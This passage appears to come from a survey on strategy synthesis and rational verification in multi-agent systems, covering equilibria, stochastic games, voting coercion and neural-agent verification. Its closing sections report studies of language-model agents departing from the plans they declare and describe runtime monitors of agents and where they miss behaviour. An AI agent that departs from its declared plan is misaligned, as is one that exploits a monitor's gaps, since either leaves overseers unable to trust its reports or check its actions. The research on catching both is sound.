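Each search is an ordinary LTL check, so checking a profile is PSPACE-complete, like checking a single strategy. The tool EAGLE checks profiles for agents with CTL goals.

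### Finding an equilibrium

In synthesis, the user supplies the model, the agents' goals and a property φ, and the program looks for an equilibrium whose path satisfies φ. φ need not be part of any agent's goal. In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two robots on a grid want to swap corners, and φ requires that they never collide. If both have somewhere safe to wait, there is an equilibrium in which they reach their corners without colliding. In another layout, one robot has nowhere to get out of the other's way, and no such equilibrium exists.

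Their tool EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) searches for equilibria as follows:

1. Translate every goal into a deterministic parity automaton and combine the automata with the model.
2. Choose a set W of agents who are to succeed.
3. For each agent j outside W, solve a parity game to find the states from which all the others, acting as a coalition, can make j fail.
4. Delete all other states. Also delete any joint action that would let j escape from these states by changing only its own action.
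5. Search what is left for a path that satisfies φ and the goals of everyone in W. If there is none, try another W.

Each agent's strategy is to follow this path as long as the others do. If agent j deviates, the others switch to the strategies from step 3 and punish j forever. The program therefore still has to compute what a coalition can enforce against an opponent, but it uses the result to deter deviations.

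If neither robot is to succeed, the carriage must stay in q0. It would stay there if both robots waited forever, but then either robot could reach its goal by pushing once. Step 4 deletes the joint action in which both wait and leaves only the one in which both push.

The other agents have to know which agent deviated in order to punish it, but deviations by different agents may lead to the same state. EVE's strategies therefore depend on the agents' actions as well as the states. In one three-agent game with five states, EVE found an equilibrium, while the tools PRALINE and MCMAS found none because their strategies depend only on the states.

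Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies φ is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals. EVE's running time is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. Gutierrez and colleagues tested the tools on a protocol in which servers either answer clients or exchange updates, and each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. The table shows how long each tool took to decide whether some equilibrium has a given property.

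| Servers | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 s | 27 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 3.5 s | 9 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 5 | 36 s | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
| 6 | 11 minutes | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
| 7 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The comparison favors EVE somewhat. The other two tools cannot answer this question directly, so the researchers had to add two artificial agents to each model.

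Simpler goals make the search much easier. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) considers goals written as GR(1) formulas, which have the form "if each of these conditions holds infinitely often, then so does each of those". It also considers agents who want a high long-run average payoff.

| Agents' goals | Property φ | Does some equilibrium satisfy φ? |
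|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | NP-complete |

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

A synthesised profile proves that some equilibrium satisfies φ, but not that every equilibrium does. In one equilibrium, robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits, so the carriage reaches position 1, but in another the robots block each other and the carriage never leaves q0. A designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the agents will play needs to know whether all of them satisfy φ.

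To prove that every equilibrium satisfies φ, a program has to search for one that satisfies ¬φ and find none. If it finds one, that equilibrium is a counterexample. EVE used this method to verify that in every equilibrium of the server protocol, at least one server is available to clients infinitely often.

This proof means little if there are no equilibria. Suppose robot 1 wants the carriage to be at position 0 after the next step, and robot 2 wants it to be anywhere else. Under any profile, one robot fails and could succeed by changing its first action, so no deterministic equilibrium exists. The claim "every equilibrium satisfies φ" is then true for every φ, even a contradictory one. To rely on such a proof, the user therefore also needs to know whether the game has an equilibrium.

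### Checking one strategy against rational opponents

Gutierrez and colleagues use "rational verification" for two questions: whether a property holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in every equilibrium. Neither question takes a strategy as input. Other researchers use the same term for a task in which the user supplies the system's strategy and the program checks it only against rational behavior by the other agents.

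*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (2023) shows that this task is coNP-complete if those agents respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves and all goals are parity conditions. Every failing strategy therefore has a short proof of failure, consisting of a path on which the system fails and evidence that the other agents could punish anyone who left it.

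*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) treats the environment as a single agent with several objectives. Once the system's strategy is fixed, it considers only Pareto-optimal paths. A path is Pareto-optimal if no other possible path meets all the objectives it meets and at least one more.

The strategy "always wait" for robot 1 fails the goal G ¬pos1 because robot 2 can push the carriage to position 1. Suppose robot 2 has two objectives: to keep the carriage at position 0 forever, and to move it to position 2 in the first step and keep it there. It cannot achieve both, so the Pareto-optimal paths are the two that achieve one of them. The carriage avoids position 1 on both paths, so "always wait" passes.

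For LTL objectives, this check is PSPACE-complete, so assuming rationality does not raise its complexity class. Bruyère and colleagues also consider designs that leave some of the system's choices open. It is 2EXPTIME-complete to check that every strategy such a design allows is correct.

Under some models of rationality, the other agents have no rational response. In the equilibrium of the passing game, player 1 threatens to choose B if the move comes back. But player 2's strategy is to choose C at every opportunity, so player 1 would do better to pass again. Subgame-perfect equilibria rule out such threats, because the strategies must still form an equilibrium after every history. The passing game has no deterministic subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 must plan to stop at some point, or player 2 will keep passing forever. But when that point comes, player 1 should wait for the next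 planned stop, because player 2 would choose C before then.

A system that left the other agents in such a situation would pass any check against rational responses. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) therefore requires the system to succeed against every response that is as rational as possible. For long-run averages, this check is Δ₂ᴾ-complete.

### Fixing strategies when outcomes are random

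In a stochastic game, the joint action determines only the probability of each next state. Each agent now wants to maximize the probability of meeting its goal. Fixing strategies again simplifies the model:

- If every agent's strategy is fixed, the result is a Markov chain, in which only chance decides what happens next. A program can compute the probability that the path meets a goal.
- If one agent is still free, the result is a Markov decision process. A program can compute the highest and lowest probabilities that this agent can bring about.

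Suppose robot 2's motor is unreliable, and each of its pushes fails with probability 1/2. Robot 1 always pushes and wants the carriage to reach position 1 from q0. Let x be the lowest probability of success that robot 2 can bring about. If robot 2 waits, robot 1 succeeds at once. If robot 2 pushes, its push fails with probability 1/2 and robot 1 succeeds. Otherwise, the carriage stays in q0 and the situation repeats. Therefore

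x = min(1, ½ + ½·x),

and the only solution is x = 1. Robot 1 succeeds with probability 1 whatever robot 2 does, and with a probability of at least 7/8 within three steps. Without probabilities, a model checker would reject this strategy.

Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, use a Markov chain and Markov decision processes to check whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium. For each agent, they compute its probability of success in the Markov chain. They then let that agent change its strategy while the others keep theirs, compute its best response in the Markov decision process, and check whether its probability of success rises.

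| Strategies allowed | Is this profile an equilibrium? | Does some equilibrium satisfy φ with probability 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Memory of limited size | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

Checking a profile with unlimited memory is harder than in a deterministic model, where a deviating agent can choose its whole path in advance. In a stochastic game, it has to react to random outcomes, so the usual algorithm needs a deterministic automaton for the goal, which can be doubly exponential in size. (The profile must still have a finite description.)

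The search for an equilibrium with a required property is undecidable even with three players who take turns. In the proof, one player can go around a loop any number of times, and that number represents the value of a counter in a simple computer. The other two players' success probabilities are chosen so that the players' strategies form an equilibrium only if the counters change correctly. An equilibrium with the required property therefore exists exactly when the computer runs forever.

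Limiting memory makes the problem decidable, but it can exclude good equilibria. In one of Hyland and colleagues' two-player games, player 2 never succeeds in any memoryless equilibrium. If the players can remember which states they have visited, another equilibrium exists in which each succeeds with probability 1/3.

### Randomized strategies in PRISM-games

Hyland and colleagues allow chance in the model but not in the strategies. PRISM-games, a probabilistic model checker for stochastic games, also lets agents randomize their choices. If robot 1 wants the carriage to be at position 0 after the next step and robot 2 does not, there is an equilibrium in which each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push. Each then succeeds with probability 1/2, and neither can raise that probability by changing only its own strategy.

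Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend the tool to any number of coalitions with separate objectives. Earlier versions could handle at most two. In their notation,

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩P≥p[F g₁]

means that robot 1 can reach its goal with probability at least p whatever the other robots do. By contrast,

⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂:rbt₃⟩⟩max=?(P[F g₁] + P[F g₂] + P[F g₃])

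asks for an equilibrium among the three robots, and returns the sum of their probabilities of success.

The tool searches for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest sum of the agents' values. If the objectives have a deadline, it works backwards from the last step and computes an equilibrium of the agents' simultaneous choices in each state. Without a deadline, it repeats this computation until the values settle. The resulting strategies can need memory as well as randomization, since an agent's best action may change when another agent reaches its goal or a deadline approaches.

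When goals have no deadline, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use approximate equilibria, called ε-equilibria, in which no coalition can gain more than ε by deviating. They do this because it is an open problem whether exact equilibria always exist in this case. They also require the game to reach, with probability 1, a point after which no coalition's result can change.

In their public good game, a lot can depend on which equilibrium the tool selects. Three players each have €10 and can invest all, half or none of it. The bank multiplies the total by a factor f and divides it equally among them. If f = 2, each player gets back only two thirds of every euro they invest, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest, although each would gain €10 if all three invested everything.

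For f = 3, every combination of investments is an equilibrium, because each player's profit is exactly what the other two invest. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list only two, one in which everyone invests everything and one in which nobody invests. Total profit across the equilibria ranges from €0 to €60, and the tool selects the one with €60. Its answer shows what the players could earn together, but gives no lower bound on their profit in other equilibria.

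Allowing randomized strategies does not make the general problem decidable. Brice notes that it is undecidable whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range if the players maximize their expected payoffs. The problem becomes NP-complete if all players are extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking. Such players consider only the worst or the best payoff that has positive probability, so the exact probabilities no longer matter.

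## Using computed strategies to inspect a design

An existence check can establish that some strategy achieves the goal, and a witness strategy also shows the designer how. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Dima and Jamroga (2022) describe functionality roughly as the ability of authorised users to complete their tasks, and security as the inability of unauthorised users to complete certain tasks. A witness strategy found when checking functionality is in effect a set of instructions for the user, while one found when checking security is a plan for an attack that the designer hoped was impossible.

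### Goals that are too easy to meet

A witness strategy can also reveal that the formula does not express what the designer meant. Kurpiewski gives an example from electronic voting. The system publishes the votes on a web bulletin board (WBB), and every voter should be able to check that her vote is there. A first attempt at this requirement is

⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F(checkWBB_ok ∨ error).

The voter can satisfy this formula by reporting an error without checking anything. A bare yes would hide the problem, but a witness strategy with the single rule "report an error" would expose it. The corrected formula requires a completed check:

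⟨⟨voter⟩⟩F(checkWBB_ok ∨ checkWBB_fail).

A second formula then requires that the voter can report an error whenever the check fails.

One of the formulas in Kurpiewski's experiments seems to have a similar flaw. It should mean that voter 1 can vote for candidate 1 without giving a coercer proof of the vote:

⟨⟨Voter1⟩⟩F(vote1 ∧ ¬give1).

In Kurpiewski's simple voting model, the voter votes, then hands over proof or refuses, and then the coercer decides whether to punish her. The goal is met as soon as she has voted, because she has not yet handed over anything, so "vote for candidate 1, then hand over the proof" is a witness strategy. A better goal would require her to have refused. Even then, the witness strategy would allow paths on which the coercer punishes her for refusing, and a designer who reads it might want to add a requirement about punishment.

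### Two strategies for damaging castle 3

Pilecki and colleagues print two strategies that SMC found for their Castles game. Castles 1 and 2 have one worker each, and castle 3 has two. Workers 1 and 2, who belong to castles 1 and 2, want to take at least one of castle 3's three health points. The first strategy has three rules per worker:

| Fallen castles | Can this worker defend now? | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
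|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Defend | Attack castle 3 |
| None | No | Attack castle 3 | No rule |
| Castle 1 | Yes | No rule | Defend |
| Castles 1 and 3 | Yes | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The second strategy has one rule per worker: if no castle has fallen and you can defend, attack castle 3.

Counting attacks and defences shows why both strategies work. No worker can defend twice in a row, so castle 3's two workers can defend at most twice in total during the first two rounds. Under the first strategy, worker 2 attacks in both rounds, while worker 1 defends castle 1 in the first round and attacks in the second. Castle 3 therefore faces three attacks with at most two defences and loses a point in at least one of the rounds. The second strategy produces four attacks, so castle 3 loses a point under it too.

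No castle can fall before the second round, because castle 3's two workers can take at most two points from another castle in the first. The three rules for fallen castles therefore do not affect whether the goal is met. They appear in the output because this version of the search follows a path until it repeats, even after the goal has been met. A worker whose castle has fallen can only do nothing, so worker 1's rule for fallen castles involves no choice.

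The search also happened to choose defence for worker 1 in the first round, but attacking would work too. To find out what the goal requires, we can go through the workers' options while all castles stand. Each worker has four actions when it can defend and three when it cannot. This gives each worker 4 · 3 = 12 ways to act, and the two workers together 12 · 12 = 144 combinations. Only 15 of these guarantee damage. In all 15, one worker attacks castle 3 in every round, and the other either does the same or alternates between defending its own castle and attacking castle 3.

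The other combinations fail for two reasons. If both workers alternate, they attack in the same rounds, and castle 3's workers can save their defences for those rounds. If at most one worker attacks castle 3, its workers can take turns defending it.

The choices in all other situations are free, so about 45 million of the 430 million uniform strategies achieve the goal. Castle 3 is vulnerable because its workers must rest between defences. A designer who relied only on the printed rules might wrongly conclude that the attack depends on worker 1 defending first.

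### Necessary rules and small strategies

Both outputs are partial strategies, and the CTL check covers every choice they leave open. Where a rule is missing, the choice is therefore guaranteed not to matter, but it may not matter even where a rule is printed.

A designer can test whether a printed rule is needed by deleting it and running the check again. In the first strategy, the three rules for fallen castles are unnecessary. The other three are needed, because if any one of them is deleted, a worker might never attack castle 3.

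Deleting rules reduces the strategy from six rules to three, but it cannot produce the two-rule strategy, in which worker 1 behaves differently. SMC found the six-rule strategy on its second attempt. In a separate search, it found the two-rule strategy on its twelfth attempt.

Finding the smallest strategy is hard in general. Ehlers measures the size of a memoryless strategy by the number of the player's positions that can occur when the player follows it. The hardness proof uses a game that we can describe in terms of people and groups:

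1. The opponent picks one of m groups, which may overlap.
2. The player names a member of that group.
3. The game passes through a chain of m + 1 positions that belong to this person, and then stays in a final position forever.

The player cannot lose this game, so finding a winning strategy is trivial. But the strategy's size depends on how many different people it names. With m groups, a strategy that names j people has size (m + 1)·j + m + 2. For ten groups, naming three people gives a size of 45, and naming six gives 78. The smallest strategy therefore names the smallest set of people that includes a member of every group, and finding such a set is NP-hard. Ehlers proves that even finding a strategy within any fixed factor of the smallest size is NP-hard.

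Another way to make a strategy readable is to write it as a natural strategy. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) gives this one for a coercer who wants a vote for a particular candidate:

1. not yet coerced → coerce the voter
2. coerced, and vote not yet requested → request the vote
3. coerced, vote requested, not yet punished, and the voter either voted for someone else or does not show the vote → punish the voter

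The formal version has 16 symbols by the paper's count. Because the rules apply in order, the second rule need not repeat "coerced", and the third need not repeat "coerced" or "vote requested". Without these repetitions, the same behavior takes 10 symbols.

Under the third rule, the coercer punishes voters who show nothing, so a design that only lets voters refuse is not enough. Voters need something false but convincing to show the coercer.

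### Improving a strategy by several criteria

The method for repairing strategies that win with full information, described in the section on searching, also simplifies them. Kurpiewski presents it as optimisation by two criteria, uniformity (fewer conflicts) and outcome (fewer reachable states). For a given order of the criteria, one strategy dominates another if it is strictly better by the first and at least as good by the second.

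Suppose the two robots want to keep the carriage away from position 1, starting from q0. One strategy is to push it to q2 and back forever. Another is for both robots to always wait. The second strategy reaches only one state, while the first reaches two. The first also requires robot 1 to act differently in q0 and q2, which it cannot tell apart because it sees only the colour of the floor. A designer can understand the second strategy at a glance.

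The improvement is smaller in larger models. The table shows Kurpiewski's results for random models with small or large groups of states that look alike.

| Model | Reachable states, before and after | States involved in conflicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 states, small groups | 92 → 83 | 61 → 0 |
| 1,000 states, small groups | 882 → 780 | 629 → 0 |
| 100 states, large groups | 94 → 66 | 58 → 36 |
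| 1,000 states, large groups | 917 → 614 | 584 → 347 |

Removing the conflicts makes a strategy executable, but few people would read one that covers 780 states. Improving a strategy on one of the two criteria can also make it worse on the other. Kurpiewski reports that improving the outcome often brings back complexity that the program had removed to achieve uniformity.

For a coalition, the program improves one member's strategy at a time, because combining the members' groups of similar states often produces a group as large as the whole model. The program does not guarantee that the result is the best possible. Kurpiewski and colleagues proved that deciding whether a partial strategy is optimal, judged by the states it can lead to, is co-NP-complete. A better strategy would be a short proof that the current one is not optimal, but no general way is known to prove optimality as briefly.

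### Finding out which goals conflict

Designers usually have several goals, and ordinary synthesis returns only "no" if the agents cannot guarantee all of them. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, compute every largest set of goals that an agent can guarantee together. Their example has three goals and an agent with two actions:

| Agent's action | Environment's response | Goals met |
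|---|---|---|
| First | One response | 1, 2 and 3 |
| First | The other response | 1 and 2 |
| Second | Either response | 2 and 3 |

The agent can guarantee goals 1 and 2 with the first action, or goals 2 and 3 with the second. It can meet all three only if the environment cooperates. The designer learns that goals 1 and 3 conflict and that goal 2 is compatible with either.

The program extends the loop for "reach p" from states to pairs of a state and a set of goals. It starts with the pairs whose state meets every goal in the set. It then adds a pair if the agent has an action after which every response leads to a state already paired with the same goals.

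The program avoids listing every set by giving each goal i a Boolean variable kᵢ, which is true if the set contains that goal. In the example, the result for the initial state is the formula ¬k₁ ∨ ¬k₃, which holds for any set that does not contain both goal 1 and goal 3. The program can also extract a strategy for any set of goals that satisfies the formula.

The method applies to finite runs in which a single agent sees everything and decides when to stop. The run must meet all the goals in the chosen set when the agent stops. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for a single goal.

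Weinhuber and colleagues report that their program is up to about 100 times faster than one that tries sets of goals separately. In their table of sample results, though, the hundredfold speedups are for tiny models that both programs solve in a fraction of a second. For models with more than 10 million states, their program is 1.6 to 9.3 times faster. The largest robot navigation problem, which has 17 goals and therefore 131,072 sets of goals, took about 17 minutes instead of 47.

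### When no strategy exists

If a coalition cannot achieve its goal, a counterstrategy is the most informative output. Ehlers notes that memoryless counterstrategies are especially easy to interpret because the game's positions already record what each side still has to achieve.

Robot 2's counterstrategy to F pos1 is to push in q0 and wait in q2. This keeps the carriage from reaching position 1, because it would get there from q0 only if robot 1 pushed alone and from q2 only if robot 2 pushed alone.

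In q0, the strategy depends on the two robots pushing equally hard. If the designer gave robot 1 a motor strong enough to prevail when both push, robot 1 could reach position 1 in one step. A yes-or-no answer would not have shown that the motor matters.

As the snowball game showed, a counterstrategy may not exist when agents choose simultaneously. The designer can still look for the cause by changing one assumption at a time. For example, robot 1 can no longer keep the carriage away from position 1 when it sees only the colour of the floor. The missing information is therefore the cause, and a texture sensor would solve the problem.

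### A budget for defending five servers

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli apply ATL*AS to a network of five servers with one attacker and two defenders. The attacker can scan a server for weaknesses and exploit one to get user access and then administrator access. The defenders can monitor a server, remove a malicious program or restore the whole server. Their actions use money from a shared budget.

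When a defender monitors a server, it sees six indicators of what has happened there. From these it computes a level of suspicion, which determines what it may do next. The researchers compare four rules for computing this level and look for the smallest budget with which the defenders can enforce

⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised_1

in a run of ten steps.

| Rule for computing suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
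|---|---|
| Proportional: a normalised risk score | 10 |
| Aggressive: the highest level at the first critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: a weighted sum of signs, compared with fixed thresholds | 14 |
| Diversity: the number of different kinds of signs | 14 |

Binary search between 1 and 20 found each number in about five existence checks. A designer can save almost 30 percent of the budget by changing how defenders interpret evidence.

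The formula guarantees less than the goal the researchers describe, which is that no server remains compromised. As printed, it seems to cover only server 1. On a finite run, "from some point on" also constrains only the last state, so the attacker could control the server for nine steps and copy its data, as long as the defenders restored it before the end. Since the attacker in this scenario wants to steal data, G ¬compromised_1 would be a more natural goal.

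The researchers write that the search also gives the defenders' most cost-effective strategy, but they report only the budgets. A witness strategy would show whether the defenders keep the attacker out or only clean up at the last moment.

The computed strategy might also depend on facts the defenders cannot see. The suspicion levels limit which actions are available, but the logic lets the defenders choose among them with full information. Real defenders may therefore need a larger budget than the table gives.

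Kurpiewski similarly uses existence checks to find out how many robots an attacker must take over to disrupt a small factory. With three robots, the attacker needs two, or only one if the robots also have to recharge their batteries.

### Coercion in the Selene voting protocol

Selene is an electronic voting protocol that lets coerced voters hide how they voted. Each voter has a secret tracking number, and the system publishes every vote next to its number. Voters learn their numbers only after the votes are public. A coerced voter can then tell the election server which vote the coercer demanded. The server returns the number of someone else's matching vote, which the voter can show the coercer as their own.

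Kurpiewski checked four claims about what the coercer can find out. The table shows the results for two voters and two candidates, with a coercer who may make demands of both voters.

| The coercer can make sure of this by the end of the election | Result |
|---|---|
| If nobody obeyed, the coercer knows that somebody disobeyed | True |
| If nobody obeyed, the coercer can identify someone who disobeyed | True |
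| If somebody disobeyed, the coercer knows that somebody did | True |
| If somebody disobeyed, the coercer can identify someone who did | False |

The model has 596,577 states. The upper and lower bounds agreed on all four claims. Computing them took about half a minute or less per claim, while MCMAS timed out.

The three positive results may arise because the coercer can count the published votes, not because the false numbers are badly designed. In an election with two voters, if neither vote is for the demanded candidate, the coercer knows that both voters disobeyed. If only one is, the coercer knows that one of them disobeyed but not which. A witness strategy would show whether the coercer does anything except wait and count, but the bounds give only truth values.

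A false number protects a voter only if somebody else has cast the demanded vote. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) describes the same limit, in which the coercer can be sure that the voter disobeyed if no vote for the demanded candidate appears. Such a result is unlikely in a large election with popular candidates, but Kurpiewski's models are too small to show how the risk changes with the size of the election. The program ran out of memory with four voters and two candidates.

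The 2009 paper also uses strategies to define coercion resistance. For everything the coercer might tell a voter to do, the voter must have an alternative that achieves her own goal without the coercer knowing whether she obeyed. The paper calls this alternative a counter strategy, though it only has to work against one particular set of instructions. The paper recommends that the protocol's specification include how to construct this strategy, because voters can defend themselves only if they know how.

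*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) applies a definition of this kind to another protocol, Loki, and reports vulnerabilities in it. The paper argues that voters need secrets agreed in advance to resist a coercer who appears at the last minute.

### Repairing a design

The methods in this section fit into a loop:

1. Synthesise a strategy for the user's task or for an attack.
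2. Read it, and find the rules and transitions on which it depends.
3. If the strategy exploits a mistake in the formula or the model, correct the mistake. If it exploits a real weakness, change the design.
4. Synthesise again, for all the goals.

The last step has to include goals that the system met before, because a repair can break them. A voting system that gives voters no information after the election makes coercion harder, but it also stops them from checking their votes.

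The designer also has to look for new attacks, since a witness strategy proves only that at least one attack exists. Suppose the designer of Castles wants to protect castle 3 and reads the first strategy that SMC printed. That strategy uses three attacks in two rounds, and two workers can defend only twice. The obvious repair is to add a third worker.

| Workers at castle 3 | Most defences in two successive rounds | First strategy (3 attacks) | Second strategy (4 attacks) |
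|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Works | Works |
| 3 | 3 | Fails | Works |
| 4 | 4 | Fails | Fails |

With three workers, the first strategy fails the check, but the castle is still vulnerable to the second. To show that no attack remains, the designer needs a negative answer that covers every strategy in the class. A complete search can provide this, and so can the upper bound for attackers who see everything, but SMC's path-based search cannot.

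With four workers at castle 3, the upper-bound check returns "no". Two workers can defend in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds, so two attackers never outnumber the defenders. This also rules out attacks that use memory.

However, castle 3's workers may still be unable to carry out this defence. The second pair has to do nothing in the first round and defend in the second. Both rounds look the same to them because in each, no castle has fallen and they are able to defend. A memoryless uniform strategy would prescribe the same action in both rounds, so the second pair would either defend in the first round and have to rest in the second, or never defend. To protect the castle, the designer must also let these workers remember which round it is or see whether the first pair can defend.

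## What the results say about agents that are built and run

We can draw conclusions about real agents from a result about a strategy only if further assumptions hold, as with the defence of castle 3. The table lists these assumptions for the four results a user can get.

| Result | Valid claim | Tempting claim that does not follow | What the tempting claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given strategy passed | In the model, the coalition meets the goal if it follows this strategy, whatever the others do | The system will meet the goal when it runs | The agents follow the strategy exactly, and the model includes everything that can happen |
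| A given strategy failed | In the model, this strategy misses the goal on at least one path | The coalition cannot achieve the goal | All other strategies fail too |
| Synthesis found a witness strategy | In the model, the coalition can achieve the goal | The coalition will achieve the goal | The agents adopt this strategy, or another that works, and the model is right |
| Synthesis found no strategy | If the search was complete, no strategy in the class searched guarantees the goal in the model | Real agents will never reach the goal | The class contains everything real agents could do, the model is right, and nobody succeeds by luck |

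### Ability and conduct

Synthesis proves that robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1, but a factory may still deliver a robot that always pushes. The carriage then reaches position 1 as soon as robot 2 waits.

A negative answer also leaves the outcome open, since it rules out only a strategy that guarantees success. The robber who cannot see the vault's code has no guaranteed way to open it, but a guess works half the time if the guard picks the code at random. So a designer who proves that attackers have no guaranteed attack has not proved that every attack fails. To prove that, the designer has to show that the vault stays closed on every path, whatever the agents do.

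The class of strategies also matters, since memory helped the warehouse robots and coin tosses helped the player in the snowball game. Language models take earlier text into account and usually choose their words partly at random, so we can infer little about them from a negative answer about memoryless deterministic strategies, and even less if the search was incomplete.

The guarantee from verifying a strategy doesn't cover an agent that departs from it, even rarely. Suppose robot 1 follows its winning strategy but pushes by mistake in one percent of the steps where it should wait. If robot 2 always waits, the first mistake moves the carriage from q0 to position 1. The chance that this happens within 100 steps is 63 percent.

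Results about equilibria also assume that agents respond rationally. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two language models in an auction where no bidder can do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. In 30 trials each, one model always bid this amount and the other did so only once, even though the theorem that truthful bidding is optimal holds for both.

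### What the model leaves out

In the carriage model, the robots push equally hard. Suppose the real robot 2 is stronger, so the carriage moves in its direction when both push. Robot 2 can then push the carriage from q0 to q2 and on to q1, even if robot 1 pushes back in q2. Robot 1's verified strategy fails, and no other strategy works either.

Some errors in a model are harmless for some results. If the model lets the other agents do more than they really can, a strategy that passed still works, because the checker covered all the real paths and some impossible ones. A strategy that failed may also work in reality, since the counterexample path may be impossible. If the model instead leaves out something the other agents can do, a strategy that failed still fails, but one that passed may not work. Both cases require that the coalition can really take the actions the strategy prescribes and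 that the goal contains no claims about abilities.

Dima and Jamroga note that a proof establishes the requirements only under the assumptions made, and that formal verification helps to uncover hidden assumptions. The coercer they describe in their own voting example can intercept unencrypted messages, but their 15-state model, which has the same steps as Kurpiewski's simple voting model, contains no messages. A proof in this model that the coercer cannot learn how a voter voted would therefore not rule out learning it by interception.

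### Strategies inside a neural network

To trim a model, the checker has to look up the action that the strategy prescribes in each state. If the strategy is a trained neural network with only a few possible inputs, a program can run the network on each input and record the resulting action. For robot 1, that takes three runs. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. They process text as tokens, which are pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens.

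Networks that read continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, have infinitely many possible inputs. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) prove that it is undecidable which states a system with such agents can reach. The problem becomes decidable when limited to a fixed number of steps, and such checks can still find errors that occur early. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers agents whose networks also remember earlier inputs.

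Another approach is to replace the network with a rule that a model checker can process. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains decision trees to imitate the networks and then checks the trees. The guarantee is for the trees, so its relevance to the networks depends on how closely the two match. Trees that used only the agents' raw observations were 78.2 percent accurate, which the researchers considered too low, so they designed 50 candidate features to improve accuracy. If errors are independent, even a tree that matches the network on 99 percent of decisions has only a 37 percent chance of matching it on 100 decisions in a row.

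### Checking a written plan

Many language-model agents write a plan before they act, and a model checker can examine that plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates the plan into a finite graph of states and the requirement into an LTL formula. With GPT-5 as the translator, the method achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.3 percent in identifying which plans met their requirements. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody verified whether the graphs meant the same as the plans.

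The guarantee covers only the plan as translated, not what the agent does next, and agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then choose their actions one at a time, with the plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every step the researchers could score, in the planned order, even if it also took other actions. Between 12 and 68 percent of runs met this standard, depending on the model and the benchmark. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6.

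| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 24% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 36% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 24% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |

When Oota and colleagues built the plan's structure into the program that runs the agent, task success rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

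In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent. Its standard instructions were to find the bug, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. The agent skipped phases, changed their order or added others, and with GPT-5 mini it usually did not reproduce the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures. Both studies used small or older language models, so the strongest current ones may follow plans more closely, but checking the plan alone cannot establish whether they do.

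### Learning a model from observed runs

A program can also watch an agent and build a model of its behavior. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, presents a tool that does this while the agent runs:

1. The developer defines the states and actions by hand. For RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs, the states include "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug", and the actions are the agent's tools.
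2. The tool records each transition and estimates its probability from the observed frequencies.
3. The probabilistic model checker Storm computes quantities such as the highest probability of reaching a successful fix.
4. If a quantity crosses a threshold, the tool can alert a person or respond automatically.

The guarantee applies to the learned model, which contains only what the agent has done so far. Koohestani acknowledges that the method cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. Suppose an agent has been in a certain state 300 times and never deleted a file there. The observed frequency of deletion is zero, but an agent that deletes a file in that state 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of producing the same record.

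The highest probability of a fix also measures the agent's ability rather than its actual behavior. The learned model is a Markov decision process, so the maximum is the probability of a fix if the agent always makes the best choice. Koohestani nevertheless uses it to predict how likely a fix is.

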